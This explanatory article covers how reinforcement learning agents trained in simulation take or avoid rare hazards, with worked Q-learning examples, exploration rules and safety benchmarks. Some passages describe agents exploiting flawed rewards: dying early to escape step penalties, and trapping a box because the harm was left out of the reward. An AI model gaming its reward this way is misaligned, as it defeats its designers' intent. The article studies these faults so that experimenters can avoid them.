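# Risk-taking and rare hazards in reinforcement learning agents trained in simulation

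## What a rare hazard is to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its later choices to increase its total score. This works well when an action's consequences occur often enough for the agent to learn them, but poorly when the harm is rare. An action that scores well ninety-nine times and ends in disaster on the hundredth looks good for most of the agent's experience.

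Researchers study the problem by training an agent in a simulated environment that contains a rare, serious hazard and recording how often the agent runs the risk. Interpreting that record is harder, because an agent may take a hazardous action when it does not know the danger, when it rates the action as worth the danger, or when it is exploring. Words such as "know" and "rate" are shorthand here for facts about a few numbers inside the program, so this section explains those numbers first.

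### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (where a robot stands, say, and how much charge its battery holds), picks an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it picks is its policy. The standard aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. That sum, taken over one episode from start to finish, is the return, and later rewards usually count for less in it:

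G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of delayed harm in the return. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 50 that arrives ten steps later counts as only about 17, so an agent can look reckless just because the harm is delayed.

To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of the return that will follow from each action in each state. This estimate is the Q-value, Q(s, a). Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects it after every step:

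Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The bracket on the right contains the new evidence, which is the reward just received plus the Q-value of the best action in the new state s′, discounted by γ. The learning rate α sets how far this evidence moves the old estimate. Suppose the old Q-value is 0.40, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, and the action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 0.50. The new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 1.45, and the Q-value moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 0.505.

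Repeated many times, such corrections pull a Q-value towards the average outcome. The Q-value doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary, so an action with steady results and one that occasionally ends in disaster get the same Q-value if their averages are equal.

### How an agent explores

An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value will never find out that it has underrated another one. So it has to try actions that look worse, and there are two common ways to make it do so.

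Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action on a share ε of steps, called the exploration rate, and the best-rated action on the rest. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, limits the random pick to the other actions, so ε = 0.1 means 90% best action and 10% something else. In Murphy's version, the random pick can also land on the best action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1 the shares are 95% and 5%. In this two-action case, the first rule produces twice as many exploratory accidents when the hazardous action is the lower-rated one, so a study of hazards has to state which rule it uses. The figures below follow Murphy's version.

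Boltzmann exploration ties the amount of exploring to the Q-values themselves. The agent picks action a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b and τ is the temperature. Near zero temperature the agent almost always takes the best-rated action, and at a high temperature it picks almost evenly. Murphy compares the two rules for a pair of actions at ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the two values are 9 and 1, the Boltzmann rule picks the better action practically every time, and when they are 5.1 and 4.9 it picks the better one only 55% of the time. The ε-greedy rule gives 95% in both cases. Either kind of exploration can fade as training goes on: Murphy mentions lowering ε to zero over time, and *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses a version of Q-learning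 whose temperature falls with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Neither rule accounts for how well the agent has tested an action, which is why *MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes both as undirected. The agent behaves the same whether a Q-value of 1 rests on three trials or three thousand. This is a problem when a hazard occurs once in a hundred trials, because three trials will probably miss it.

### Hazardous actions and rare events

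Malfaz and Salichs, in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, define a risky action as one that gives positive results on average but occasionally a very bad one. Their example is eating mushrooms, which usually taste good and satisfy hunger but occasionally poison somebody. They argue that plain Q-learning does not steer an agent away from such an action because the algorithm keeps the average and discards the worst experience. The agent drops an action that often does damage because its Q-value falls, but if the damage is rare and the average stays positive, the Q-value stays positive too.

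Their definition leaves out a case that matters just as much in practice, where the action earns a reward on nearly every trial but the rare loss is large enough to make the average reward negative. More broadly, a hazardous action is one that usually earns a reward but, with some small probability p, triggers a harmful event, the hazard. Its average reward can be positive or negative. The distinction matters because Q-learning does learn to avoid an action with a negative average if it has enough experience, but getting that experience is difficult.

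A hazard in this sense depends on what the agent does. That separates it from the events in Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, which strike whatever action the agent takes: a link in a computer network fails, a gust of wind rolls a robot over, a market falls into turmoil. Malfaz and Salichs draw this contrast themselves. In slightly altered notation, Frank and colleagues write the probability of reaching the next state as

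P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − q) · f(s′ | s, a) + q · g(s′ | s)

where q is the small chance of a rare event in state s, f describes normal operation and g describes what happens when the event strikes. The action a appears in f and is missing from g. They also require the event to have a large effect on the expected return, so an oddity that happens once in a thousand steps and changes nothing does not count.

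A rare loss should change which of two actions an agent prefers only if the choice affects the loss's probability or size. Suppose one action normally gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, but each has a 0.01 probability of causing a loss of 200 instead. Their expected values are −1.01 and −2.00, so the first action is better by 0.99, and this gap would be the same if the loss were 50 or 5,000. Learning the exact size of the loss would improve the agent's forecast but not change this choice, though the agent might still benefit from preparing for the event or avoiding states where it is more likely. If only the first action can trigger the loss, the size does matter, and the first action is better only when the loss is below 99.

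### The example gamble

A single choice is enough to show this. The hazardous action pays +1 with probability 0.99 and costs L with probability 0.01, while the safe action pays 0. The episode ends after the choice, so discounting plays no part. The expected value of the hazardous action is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × L = 0.99 − 0.01L

which is zero at L = 99. At L = 50 it is +0.49, and at L = 200 it is −1.01. The successful trials look identical in the two cases.

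A risk-neutral agent ranks actions by expected return alone, so it should take the gamble at L = 50 and refuse it at L = 200. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected return to avoid bad outcomes, and may refuse even at L = 50, giving up an expected 0.49 per opportunity. A risk-seeking agent accepts a lower expected return for a chance of good outcomes, and may take the gamble at L = 200.

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 72 papers, gives a general form for such attitudes as expected return minus β times ω, where ω is a measure of risk and β is its weight. An agent with β = 0 is risk-neutral. The gamble at L = 50 has a standard deviation of about 5.07, so if ω is the standard deviation, an agent refuses it once β exceeds roughly 0.097.

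Researchers use these labels differently. Malfaz and Salichs call an agent risk-seeking when their method's "daring factor" is near 1. At exactly 1, the method is ordinary Q-learning, which ranks actions by their average return. By the definitions above, that agent is risk-neutral and seems daring only in comparison with a more cautious one.

Exploration also affects how often an agent takes the gamble. The table gives the share of opportunities on which an agent with exactly correct Q-values takes it (the hazardous-choice rate), computed from the two exploration rules.

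| Loss L | Expected value | Risk-neutral choice | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.49 | take | 95% | 62% |
| 99 | 0 | indifferent | depends on how ties break | 50% |
| 200 | −1.01 | refuse | 5% | 27% |

At L = 200, the Boltzmann agent has more than five times as many accidents as the ε-greedy agent, even though both have the same perfect estimates. The effect of a given temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the Boltzmann agent as dividing its temperature by ten, but doesn't change how the ε-greedy agent behaves.

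### Three reasons for one action

An agent misestimates the danger when its Q-value for the hazardous action is far from the true expected return. About three in four agents would try the gamble thirty times without an accident. At L = 200, such an agent has a Q-value near +1, although the true expected return is −1.01. It needs more experience of the hazard, or better use of the little it has. Simulation can supply more experience. Frank and colleagues make rare events more frequent during training and correct the estimates for the change. An accident on an early trial can instead leave the Q-value far too low, so that the agent turns down the gamble at L = 50 and appears risk-averse.

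An agent accepts the danger when its estimates are right and the hazardous action still ranks highest. More experience will only confirm the choice. A designer who dislikes it has to change the reward or the risk criterion (the quantity that training maximises). Sometimes the designer should change neither, since at L = 50 the gamble is the correct choice for a risk-neutral agent.

Exploration is a third reason an agent may take the gamble, and the remedy is to explore less or to keep exploration away from dangerous actions. A harsher penalty may do nothing. If L rises from 200 to 2,000, an ε-greedy agent with exact Q-values still takes the gamble on 5% of opportunities, because its random picks ignore the Q-values. A Boltzmann agent at τ = 1 would almost stop taking it. Accepting the risk is therefore harder to distinguish from exploring under the Boltzmann rule, where every choice depends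 on both the estimate and chance, but one can still test for the difference by lowering the temperature and checking whether the agent keeps taking the gamble.

The survey by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues distinguishes three related kinds of risk. Domain risk is the chance that an action turns out badly however well the agent knows it, like the 1% in the gamble. Exploration risk covers bad outcomes from actions the agent hasn't yet tried enough, and it can vanish with experience. Policy risk arises when the agent, by following its policy, misses a better outcome that another action might have brought. These categories only partly match the three reasons. In the survey's scheme, a poorly understood danger is an exploration risk whether the agent met it through a random pick or a confident mistake, but these two causes need different fixes.

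You cannot tell from the number of accidents why an agent took the hazardous action. For example, suppose three agents each face the gamble 20,000 times, spread evenly over twenty states. The first has exact Q-values, explores at ε = 0.1 and faces L = 200 everywhere. The second does not explore and also faces L = 200 everywhere, but its Q-value is wrongly positive in one state. The third does not explore and has exact Q-values, but L is 50 in one state. Each agent takes the hazardous action about 1,000 times and has about ten accidents.

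Lowering ε would correct the first agent but not the other two. To tell the three apart, an experimenter has to turn off exploration and compare the choices each agent still makes with the true expected values.

### Why the work happens in simulation

That comparison requires the true values, which the experimenter has in a simulated environment because they set p and L. Simulated accidents also do no damage, so the experimenter can repeat them. Ten thousand tries at the example gamble produce about a hundred disasters, whereas a real robot might not survive the first.

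*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists the wider problem, which it calls safe exploration, among five practical research problems. A learning agent has to take actions whose consequences it does not understand, and some of those may destroy it or trap it in a state it cannot leave. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper notes that common exploration rules such as ε-greedy make no attempt to avoid such situations. It is an early statement of the problem for modern machine learning, though it cites a sizable earlier literature.

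Amodei and colleagues also distinguish harm caused by a wrong objective, which would persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from harm caused by the agent learning from too little or poorly chosen experience. In the first case, the agent accepts a danger its designer would refuse. The second includes both misestimation and exploration.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recommends doing as much exploration as possible in simulation because this leaves less opportunity for catastrophe. According to the paper, some real-world exploration will probably still be necessary, since a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations, but an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world.

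## Designing a simulated environment with a rare hazard

The experimenter decides how likely the harm is, how large a penalty it carries and what the agent could do instead. The experimenter also decides what the agent sees beforehand, when the harm arrives, whether the episode continues afterwards and how the program records the damage. These decisions determine which explanations of a hazardous action a study can rule out. A poor choice can make an agent look reckless when it is only maximising the return that the experimenter defined.

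### Probability, cost and the safe alternative

With the payoffs of the example gamble, the break-even loss is L = (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the loss. It rises from 99 to 999 when p falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A study should test losses above and below this value. At p = 0.01, an agent that takes the gamble at L = 50 may have accurate estimates or may never have encountered the hazard. A second run at L = 200 distinguishes these cases, because a risk-neutral agent with accurate estimates would refuse the gamble.

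Changing p while holding the expected value fixed isolates the effect of rarity. A hazard with p = 0.1 and L = 19.1 has the same expected value, −1.01, as one with p = 0.01 and L = 200. With exploration off, an ordinary Q-learning agent with enough experience avoids both. If it avoids the frequent hazard but takes the rare one, it probably has too little experience of the rare one, and longer training should lead it to avoid both hazards.

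The environment needs a safe alternative that the agent can reach and whose value the experimenter knows. If every route to the goal crosses the hazard, the hazardous-choice rate reflects the map's layout rather than the agent's behavior. The value of the alternative also changes the break-even point. At L = 50, the gamble has an expected value of 0.49, so a risk-neutral agent should take it if the safe action returns 0 but not if it returns 0.6.

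### The cliff-walking grid

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning has a small example in which the safe path is a few steps longer than the shortest one. The agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a path one row further up takes 15.

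The textbook compares Q-learning with a close relative called SARSA, whose update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · Q(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, including random ones. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, an agent on the edge steps off by accident 2.5% of the time at each cell, so roughly one crossing in four ends in a fall. Q-learning leaves these future accidents out of its estimates and settles on the edge path. SARSA includes them, so its agent learns to walk further from the cliff. The SARSA agent earns more during training, although the edge path is better once exploration stops. If ε falls gradually to zero, SARSA also learns the edge path.

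Neither the Q-learning agent nor the SARSA agent has a setting for risk, although the Q-learning agent looks more reckless because it falls more often during training. It falls only because it explores, and its estimates are correct for an agent that does not explore.

The cliff's hazard is also certain, since every step over the edge ends in a fall. To make the hazard rare, an experimenter could let the ground give way with a small probability at each of the ten edge cells. The detour adds two steps, so with exploration off, a risk-neutral agent should keep to the edge when that probability is below about 0.002 and take the detour when it is higher.

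### What the agent can see, and when the harm arrives

Suppose a warning light comes on at one opportunity in ten, and the hazard can strike only when the light is on, with probability 0.1. The overall probability is still 0.01. At L = 50, an agent that observes the light should gamble when it is off and refuse when it is on, earning 0.90 per opportunity. An agent that cannot observe the light does best by always gambling, earning 0.49 per opportunity. More training will not prevent its accidents, because it lacks the information needed to avoid them. Running the task with and without the light shows how much of the hazardous-choice rate is due to this missing information.

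Robots in the common benchmarks can usually sense a hazard before they reach it. The robots in *SB-TRPO*, a 2025 paper on training under strict safety limits, detect hazards with lidar, a sensor that measures distances. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) offer both lidar readings and 64-by-64-pixel camera images, and they describe learning safe behaviour from images as largely unsolved. An agent that relies on images may enter a hazard because it failed to recognise it, so entering one is weak evidence about its attitude to risk.

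Discounting shrinks a delayed loss, so delay can reverse an agent's choice even when p and L stay the same. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 200 that arrives ten steps after the gamble is discounted to about 70, below the break-even point of 99, so a risk-neutral agent takes a gamble that it would refuse if the loss were immediate. Raising γ to 1 removes this effect. An agent that then refuses the immediate loss but still accepts the delayed one has probably not linked the loss to the earlier action. Most research avoids this difficulty by using immediate risks, which made up 127 of the 178 risks that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found in their survey.

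### When dying early is the better return

Ending an episode when the agent has a fatal accident also spares it all the penalties it would otherwise have received later. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is 40 steps away and gives no reward, and death adds a penalty of 30 to that of the step. The table gives the returns of three simple behaviours, with a limit of 200 steps per episode.

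| Behaviour | No discounting | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die on the first step | −31 | −31 | −31 |
| Walk to the goal | −40 | −33.1 | −17.4 |
| Wander until the time limit | −200 | −86.6 | −20.0 |

Without discounting, an agent that maximises return should die at once if it can, because dying loses it the least reward. It is not misjudging the danger or seeking risk. At γ = 0.95 the problem disappears because the later step penalties lose most of their weight. Researchers who varied γ could therefore mistake this fault in their reward for evidence that far-sighted agents take more risks.

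In the logs, the average return improves while episodes become shorter and fewer of them reach the goal. An untrained agent that wanders to the time limit gets −200, so a rise to −31 looks like excellent progress. The experimenter needs to record why each episode ended as well as its return.

A rare hazard makes the error harder to spot. If an action kills with probability 0.01, dying on purpose takes about a hundred tries, so the agent does better by walking to the goal. But while more than 31 steps remain, dying still yields a higher return than continuing, so the agent has no reason to avoid the hazard. It will appear to ignore the danger until it gets close to the goal, and a plot of hazardous choices against distance from the goal would show this.

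One correction is to raise the death penalty. A penalty above 39 makes walking to the goal better than dying on the first step, and one above 199 makes even aimless wandering better. But this also changes L, which may be the quantity under study. The experimenter can instead return the agent to the start after an accident, as the cliff-walking grid does, or keep applying the step cost until the time limit. The experimenter can also drop the step cost and reward the goal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 on the fortieth step is worth about 68 at the start, so the agent still benefits from reaching the goal sooner and no longer has an incentive to die.

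The program must also distinguish death from a time limit. No future return exists after death, so the Q-learning update should use only the last reward. If a time limit exists only to keep training runs short, the update should still include the value of the next state. Otherwise the agent learns that reaching the time limit ends future penalties, as death does.

*AI Safety Approach for Minimizing Collisions in Autonomous Navigation* (Abdulghani, Abdulghani and colleagues, 2023) describes a walled yard, built in the commercial game engine Unity, where an agent finds a box and takes it to a goal while other characters walk across its path. The agent senses obstacles in all directions. A collision adds to a counter and the episode continues, so the agent cannot end an episode early by crashing. The team trained four models with different network sizes and training lengths, ran them for thirty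 minutes, and reported a drop in collisions from 134 to 52. One model per setting is too few to separate the effect of the settings from chance, and a hazard that occurs 52 times in half an hour is not rare.

Rosser, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Strangely Behaving Intelligent Agents to Determine Human Intervention*, tried a penalty of 1 for collisions and a rule that ends the episode on contact. Their extended tasks gave a reward of 10 for success and step penalties that totaled 1 over a full episode. Under the ending rule alone, an agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal gets about −1 if it runs out of time and nearly 0 if it crashes at once, so crashing early gives a better return until the agent starts to succeed. Adding the collision penalty would remove that incentive.

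### The survival bandit

Termination can change an agent's attitude to risk even when nobody has made a mistake in the reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse an agent that has to stop when its resources run out. They build on the survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with fixed outcome probabilities and each reward changes its budget b:

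bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, Rₜ)

The budget cannot fall below zero, and at zero the process ends. A loss larger than the budget therefore costs the agent only what it has left. The agent maximises the expected sum of these clipped rewards over a fixed number of rounds, and no term in that sum expresses a liking or dislike of risk. Its value for an action a in round t is

qₜ(b, a) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) · vₜ₊₁(b′)

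where v is the value of continuing optimally and the sum runs over the budgets b′ that the agent might have next. The first term favours gambling because it cuts off large losses. The second favours caution, because an agent with no budget has no future rewards.

Which term dominates depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. If the budget is large enough, the agent chooses by ordinary expected reward. In the proof, a budget equal to the number of remaining rounds times the largest possible gain or loss is enough.

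With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent can prefer the action most likely to keep it going. It does so if that action's advantage in survival probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the sum of the immediate reward given up and the difference between the best and worst future values, divided by the best future value. Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect this threshold to shrink as the horizon grows, but their argument for this is informal.

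When the budget is small and few rounds are left, the agent can instead choose by the good outcomes alone. In the last round, it does so whenever the riskier action's advantage in good outcomes is at least as large as the budget.

Their coin example shows the reversal. A silver coin always adds 1 to the agent's budget. A gold coin adds 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, so its ordinary expected value is 0. An agent with a budget of 1 in the last round can lose only 1, which makes gold worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. With the same budget and three rounds left, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of 6.88, against 6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds left, the figures are 10 for gold and 11 for silver, so silver becomes the better first choice.

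A larger penalty may not help. In the last round, an agent with a budget of 10 values the example gamble at 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 whether L is 50 or 200. An owner who must pay the full loss would want the agent to refuse the gamble when L is 200. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer can steer the agent away from an outcome by rewarding the results of another action, if the two actions share no outcomes. If they do share outcomes, a solution is not guaranteed.

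By the definitions used so far, this agent is risk-neutral about the return it receives. An observer who counts the whole loss would see it as risk-seeking, while one who compares single rounds and ignores the future would see it as risk-averse. Researchers whose environment limits lives, fuel or money should therefore compute the best policy under those limits before attributing an agent's choice to its attitude toward risk.

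The results apply to an agent that has a single resource, knows the exact probabilities and plans perfectly. They do not show that a learning agent would find the same policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on the coin game. With three rounds, the three models built for extended reasoning chose gold when they had time to compute, and the other two chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver, but one of them left the cap on losses out of its calculation. The researchers present the test as an illustration without statistical weight.

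### Harm in the reward or in a separate cost

The experimenter also has to decide where to record the harm. If it enters the reward, as in the example gamble, the experimenter sets the size of the penalty, and the agent may accept accidents when the gains outweigh it. The agent's choice then shows how it trades harm against gain. If harm goes into a separate cost signal, the usual aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a limit d. The experimenter can then test whether the agent obeyed the limit, but the limit itself permits some harm.

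A designer can also keep information about harm out of everything the agent receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small grid puzzles from DeepMind, gives each environment a reward function and a separate safety performance function. In some environments, the two functions deliberately differ to test what an agent does when its reward omits something the designer cares about.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for a puzzle on a six-by-six board where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box straight down traps it permanently in a corner, which earns a reward of 45 but scores only 35 on the safety measure. The detour that pushes the box sideways scores 43 on both. An agent that has learned the rewards perfectly will trap the box, because the designer left the harm out of the reward.

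Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, moved the work to simulated robots that move continuously. The simplest robot, Point, turns and drives around a flat arena towards a goal that moves each time the robot reaches it. The software Safety Gym depended on stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on the current version of its physics simulator and added robots, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks. A robot incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard area, touches a pillar, or touches or moves a fragile vase. In the velocity tasks, the cost depends on speed.

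A limit on average cost suits frequent, small harms better than rare disasters. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost stays below 25 per episode. A policy with a 1% chance per episode of a disaster costing 1,000 has an expected cost of 10 and would pass. They average over 128 evaluation episodes, and in more than a quarter of such evaluations this disaster would never occur. *SB-TRPO* sets the limit to zero, which in principle rules out this policy, though a finite test can still miss the disaster.

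### Making a standard task test rare harm

All of these suites remain in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the gridworlds to language models as text, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* pairs five of them with office-like versions, such as a database migration. *SB-TRPO* uses Safety-Gymnasium, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the original Safety Gym alongside two similar robot suites. Newer alternatives include *HASARD* (2025), which has six environments built on the Doom video game engine, and CRAX, which runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. This speed is useful for rare hazards because they need many trials.

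But few of these environments contain a rare hazard. CRAX penalizes a robot every time it hits an obstacle or exceeds a speed limit. The gridworld with an off switch involves chance, but it can freeze the agent in half of all episodes. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found the same pattern in work from 2017 to 2022. Of the 178 risks they surveyed, 112 were certain once the agent took the relevant action in the relevant state. Only four had a probability between 1% and 10%, and none fell below 1%, though the survey could not classify 35. An agent that does well on such tasks has shown that it can avoid frequent harms.

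A small change to the reward can turn a standard task into a test of rare harm. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, took Safety Gym's Point robot and goal task and made the hazard areas penalise the robot only some of the time:

r(s, a) = R(s, a) + 1[robot in hazard] · L · B

R is the ordinary reward, the bracket equals 1 inside a hazard area and 0 outside, and L is negative in this formula. B is a random draw that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In one version, one large hazard lies on the straight line to the goal, with p = 0.05. In the other, several small hazards surround the approach to the goal, with p = 0.03. The layout includes a longer, safe route, and the experimenter can count entries into the hazard separately from penalties.

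The team compared three existing risk-averse methods with a new one of its own, which models the extreme end of the return distribution, and trained five agents with each method. With the large hazard, agents trained by the existing methods spent between 11% and 18% of their steps inside it on average. Agents trained by the new method spent none there, but took about 254 steps per episode, compared with 198 to 220 for the others. With the small hazards, agents trained by the new method spent 2.6% of their steps inside them, compared with 13% to 22% for the others.

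These probabilities apply to each step, though, and a robot takes many steps to cross a zone. At p = 0.05, a 20-step crossing has a 64% chance of at least one penalty. The agents that spent 18% of a 210-step episode in the large hazard would have received about two penalties per episode, so the harm was not rare for them. An experimenter who wants a 1% chance of harm per crossing can make a single draw when the robot enters the zone or, for a 20-step crossing, set p near 0.0005.

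## What an agent learns from a hazard it seldom meets

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about a hazard only by triggering it. If each try of the hazardous action triggers it with probability p, the chance of n tries without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.01, about 37% of agents that try the example gamble 100 times will have no accident and will rate it near +1, whatever the size of L. For a 95% chance of at least one accident, an agent needs about 3/p tries (299 at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001).

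Once an agent prefers the safe action, it seldom tries the gamble. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it does so on only 5% of steps, so 299 tries take about 6,000 steps.

Even an agent that has had an accident may rank the actions wrongly. If it rates the gamble by the average outcome over n tries with k accidents, it accepts when that average is positive, which means n is greater than (1 + L)k. At L = 200, an agent with one accident in 300 tries wrongly accepts the gamble, and at L = 50, an agent with two accidents in 100 tries wrongly refuses it. The table gives the share of agents that make each mistake after a fixed number of tries.

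| Tries | Wrongly accept at L = 200 | Wrongly refuse at L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 26% |
| 300 | 20% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.3% |

All these agents are risk-neutral and average their outcomes correctly. Those in the middle column look reckless and those in the right column look timid only because of the accidents they happened to have.

### One agent and two gambles

The table assumes that every agent keeps trying the gamble. A real learner tries it more or less often depending on what has happened so far, which changes the result a great deal.

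Suppose an agent starts with a Q-value of 0 for the gamble, learns at α = 0.1 and explores at ε = 0.1. Each episode ends after one choice, so the update is Q ← 0.9Q + 0.1r. After n safe outcomes the Q-value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after ten and 0.96 after thirty.

At L = 200, the first accident typically drops the gamble's Q-value from nearly 1 to 0.9 − 20 = −19.1, far below the true expected value of −1.01. Each safe outcome then closes a tenth of the gap to 1. After n safe outcomes the Q-value is 1 − 20.1 × 0.9ⁿ, which becomes positive at n = 29. Until then the agent tries the gamble only when it explores, so 29 tries take about 580 steps. In one recovery out of four, a second accident prolongs the wait. Once the Q-value is positive, the agent prefers the bad gamble again, takes it on 95% of steps, and has its next accident about 105 steps later on average.

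At L = 50, the same agent's Q-value falls to −4.1 and takes 16 safe tries to recover. For about 320 steps, the agent avoids a gamble that is worth taking.

These figures give the long-run rates. At L = 200, the Q-value is positive when the last 29 tries were free of accidents, except in a few cases where two older accidents keep it negative. It is positive before 74% of tries. Those tries take about one step each and the other 26% take 20, so the average is 5.9 steps per try, and the agent takes the hazardous option at 17% of opportunities. At L = 50, the same calculation gives 25%. With exact Q-values, the rates would be 5% at L = 200 and 95% at L = 50. Raising L from 50 to 200 should therefore reverse the agent's choice, but it lowers the rate by only eight percentage points.

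The problem remains even if learning and exploration are switched off. If this were done at a random step, the resulting agent would always gamble in 13% of cases at L = 200 and in 22% at L = 50, and would never gamble in the rest. A single snapshot is therefore weak evidence of how the agent weighs risk.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, gave a general account of the cautious half of this pattern. A learner that repeats what has worked and drops what has not becomes biased against actions that at first look worse than they are. The bias particularly affects risky and unfamiliar actions, and an observer may mistake it for an aversion to risk. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold stoves too (Fujikawa, 2009, *On the relative importance of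 the hot stove effect*).

A smaller example shows where the bias comes from. An action pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. An agent tries it once. If the result is +1, the agent tries it again and averages the two results. If the result is −1, it stops. Half of such agents end with an estimate of −1, a quarter with 0 and a quarter with +1. Their average estimate is −0.25, although every draw was fair. The average is too low because a second try reduces the overestimates on average, but agents that underestimate the action never try it again.

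An ε-greedy agent never completely stops trying an action, but its estimate of the action is still biased. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains even when a poor first impression only leads to fewer samples. He also finds that most Bayesian learners end up underestimating the action, although the average belief across all of them is correct.

If exploration falls to zero, the effect becomes permanent. An agent with α = 0.1 that always takes the best-rated action will play the gamble until its first accident, after about 100 tries on average, and then never play it again. This happens whether L is 50 or 200.

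A rare loss can also make a learner risk-seeking. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble of equal expected value, but can become risk-seeking when the gamble is negatively skewed, meaning that its bad outcomes are rare and large. The example gamble is negatively skewed, and at the break-even loss of 99, the 74% of agents that have seen only gains after 30 tries prefer it to the safe action. They will look risk-seeking until their first accident, then risk-averse for some time.

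Slower learning weakens the hot stove effect. At α = 0.001, an accident at L = 50 lowers a Q-value of 1 only to 0.95, so the agent continues with a gamble that is worth taking. Denrell and March warn that such protection also makes a learner persist with bad actions, as happens at L = 200. There, an agent that has reached a Q-value of 1 through luck needs about 690 more tries, with about seven accidents, before its expected Q-value falls to zero.

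The other remedy is to show the agent, whenever it chooses the safe option, what reward the gamble would have given. In a simulator, the experimenter can draw that outcome on every step and use it to update the gamble's Q-value. This removes the cause of the bias, because how much the agent learns about the gamble no longer depends on its current estimate of the gamble's value. At L = 50, recovery from an accident takes 16 steps instead of 320.

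| Agent at ε = 0.1, long-run rate | L = 50 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Q-values | 95% | 5% |
| α = 0.1, sees only its own outcome | 25% | 17% |
| α = 0.1, sees the outcomes of both actions | 81% | 72% |

In the last row, full feedback nearly corrects the agent's behaviour at L = 50, but at L = 200 it makes the agent take the bad gamble four times as often. This agent forgets an accident after 29 safe outcomes, a second fault that the hot stove effect had hidden. With full feedback, it sees that many safe outcomes in 29 steps. The 2007 model likewise implies that information about forgone payoffs increases risk-taking.

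Evidence that people show the hot stove effect is mixed. Fujikawa had 42 students choose 400 times between a button that paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and one that always paid 3. The risky button has the higher expected value, but they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. He attributes the result to a hot stove effect that roughly cancelled people's tendency to underweight rare outcomes. But Biele, Erev and Ert found that their typical participant did not learn to become risk-averse (*Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*).

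People adapt less well when an option improves than when one gets worse, and full feedback only partly removes this difference. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who saw only the payoffs of their own choices chose the better option 67% of the time when an option had been getting worse, but 44% when it had been getting better. When they also saw the payoffs of the options they hadn't chosen, the figures were 64% and 52%, so about half of the gap remained. Even people who could see that an option had improved were slow to return to it, a bias that a Q-learning agent doesn't have unless somebody builds it in.

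### What the learning rate remembers

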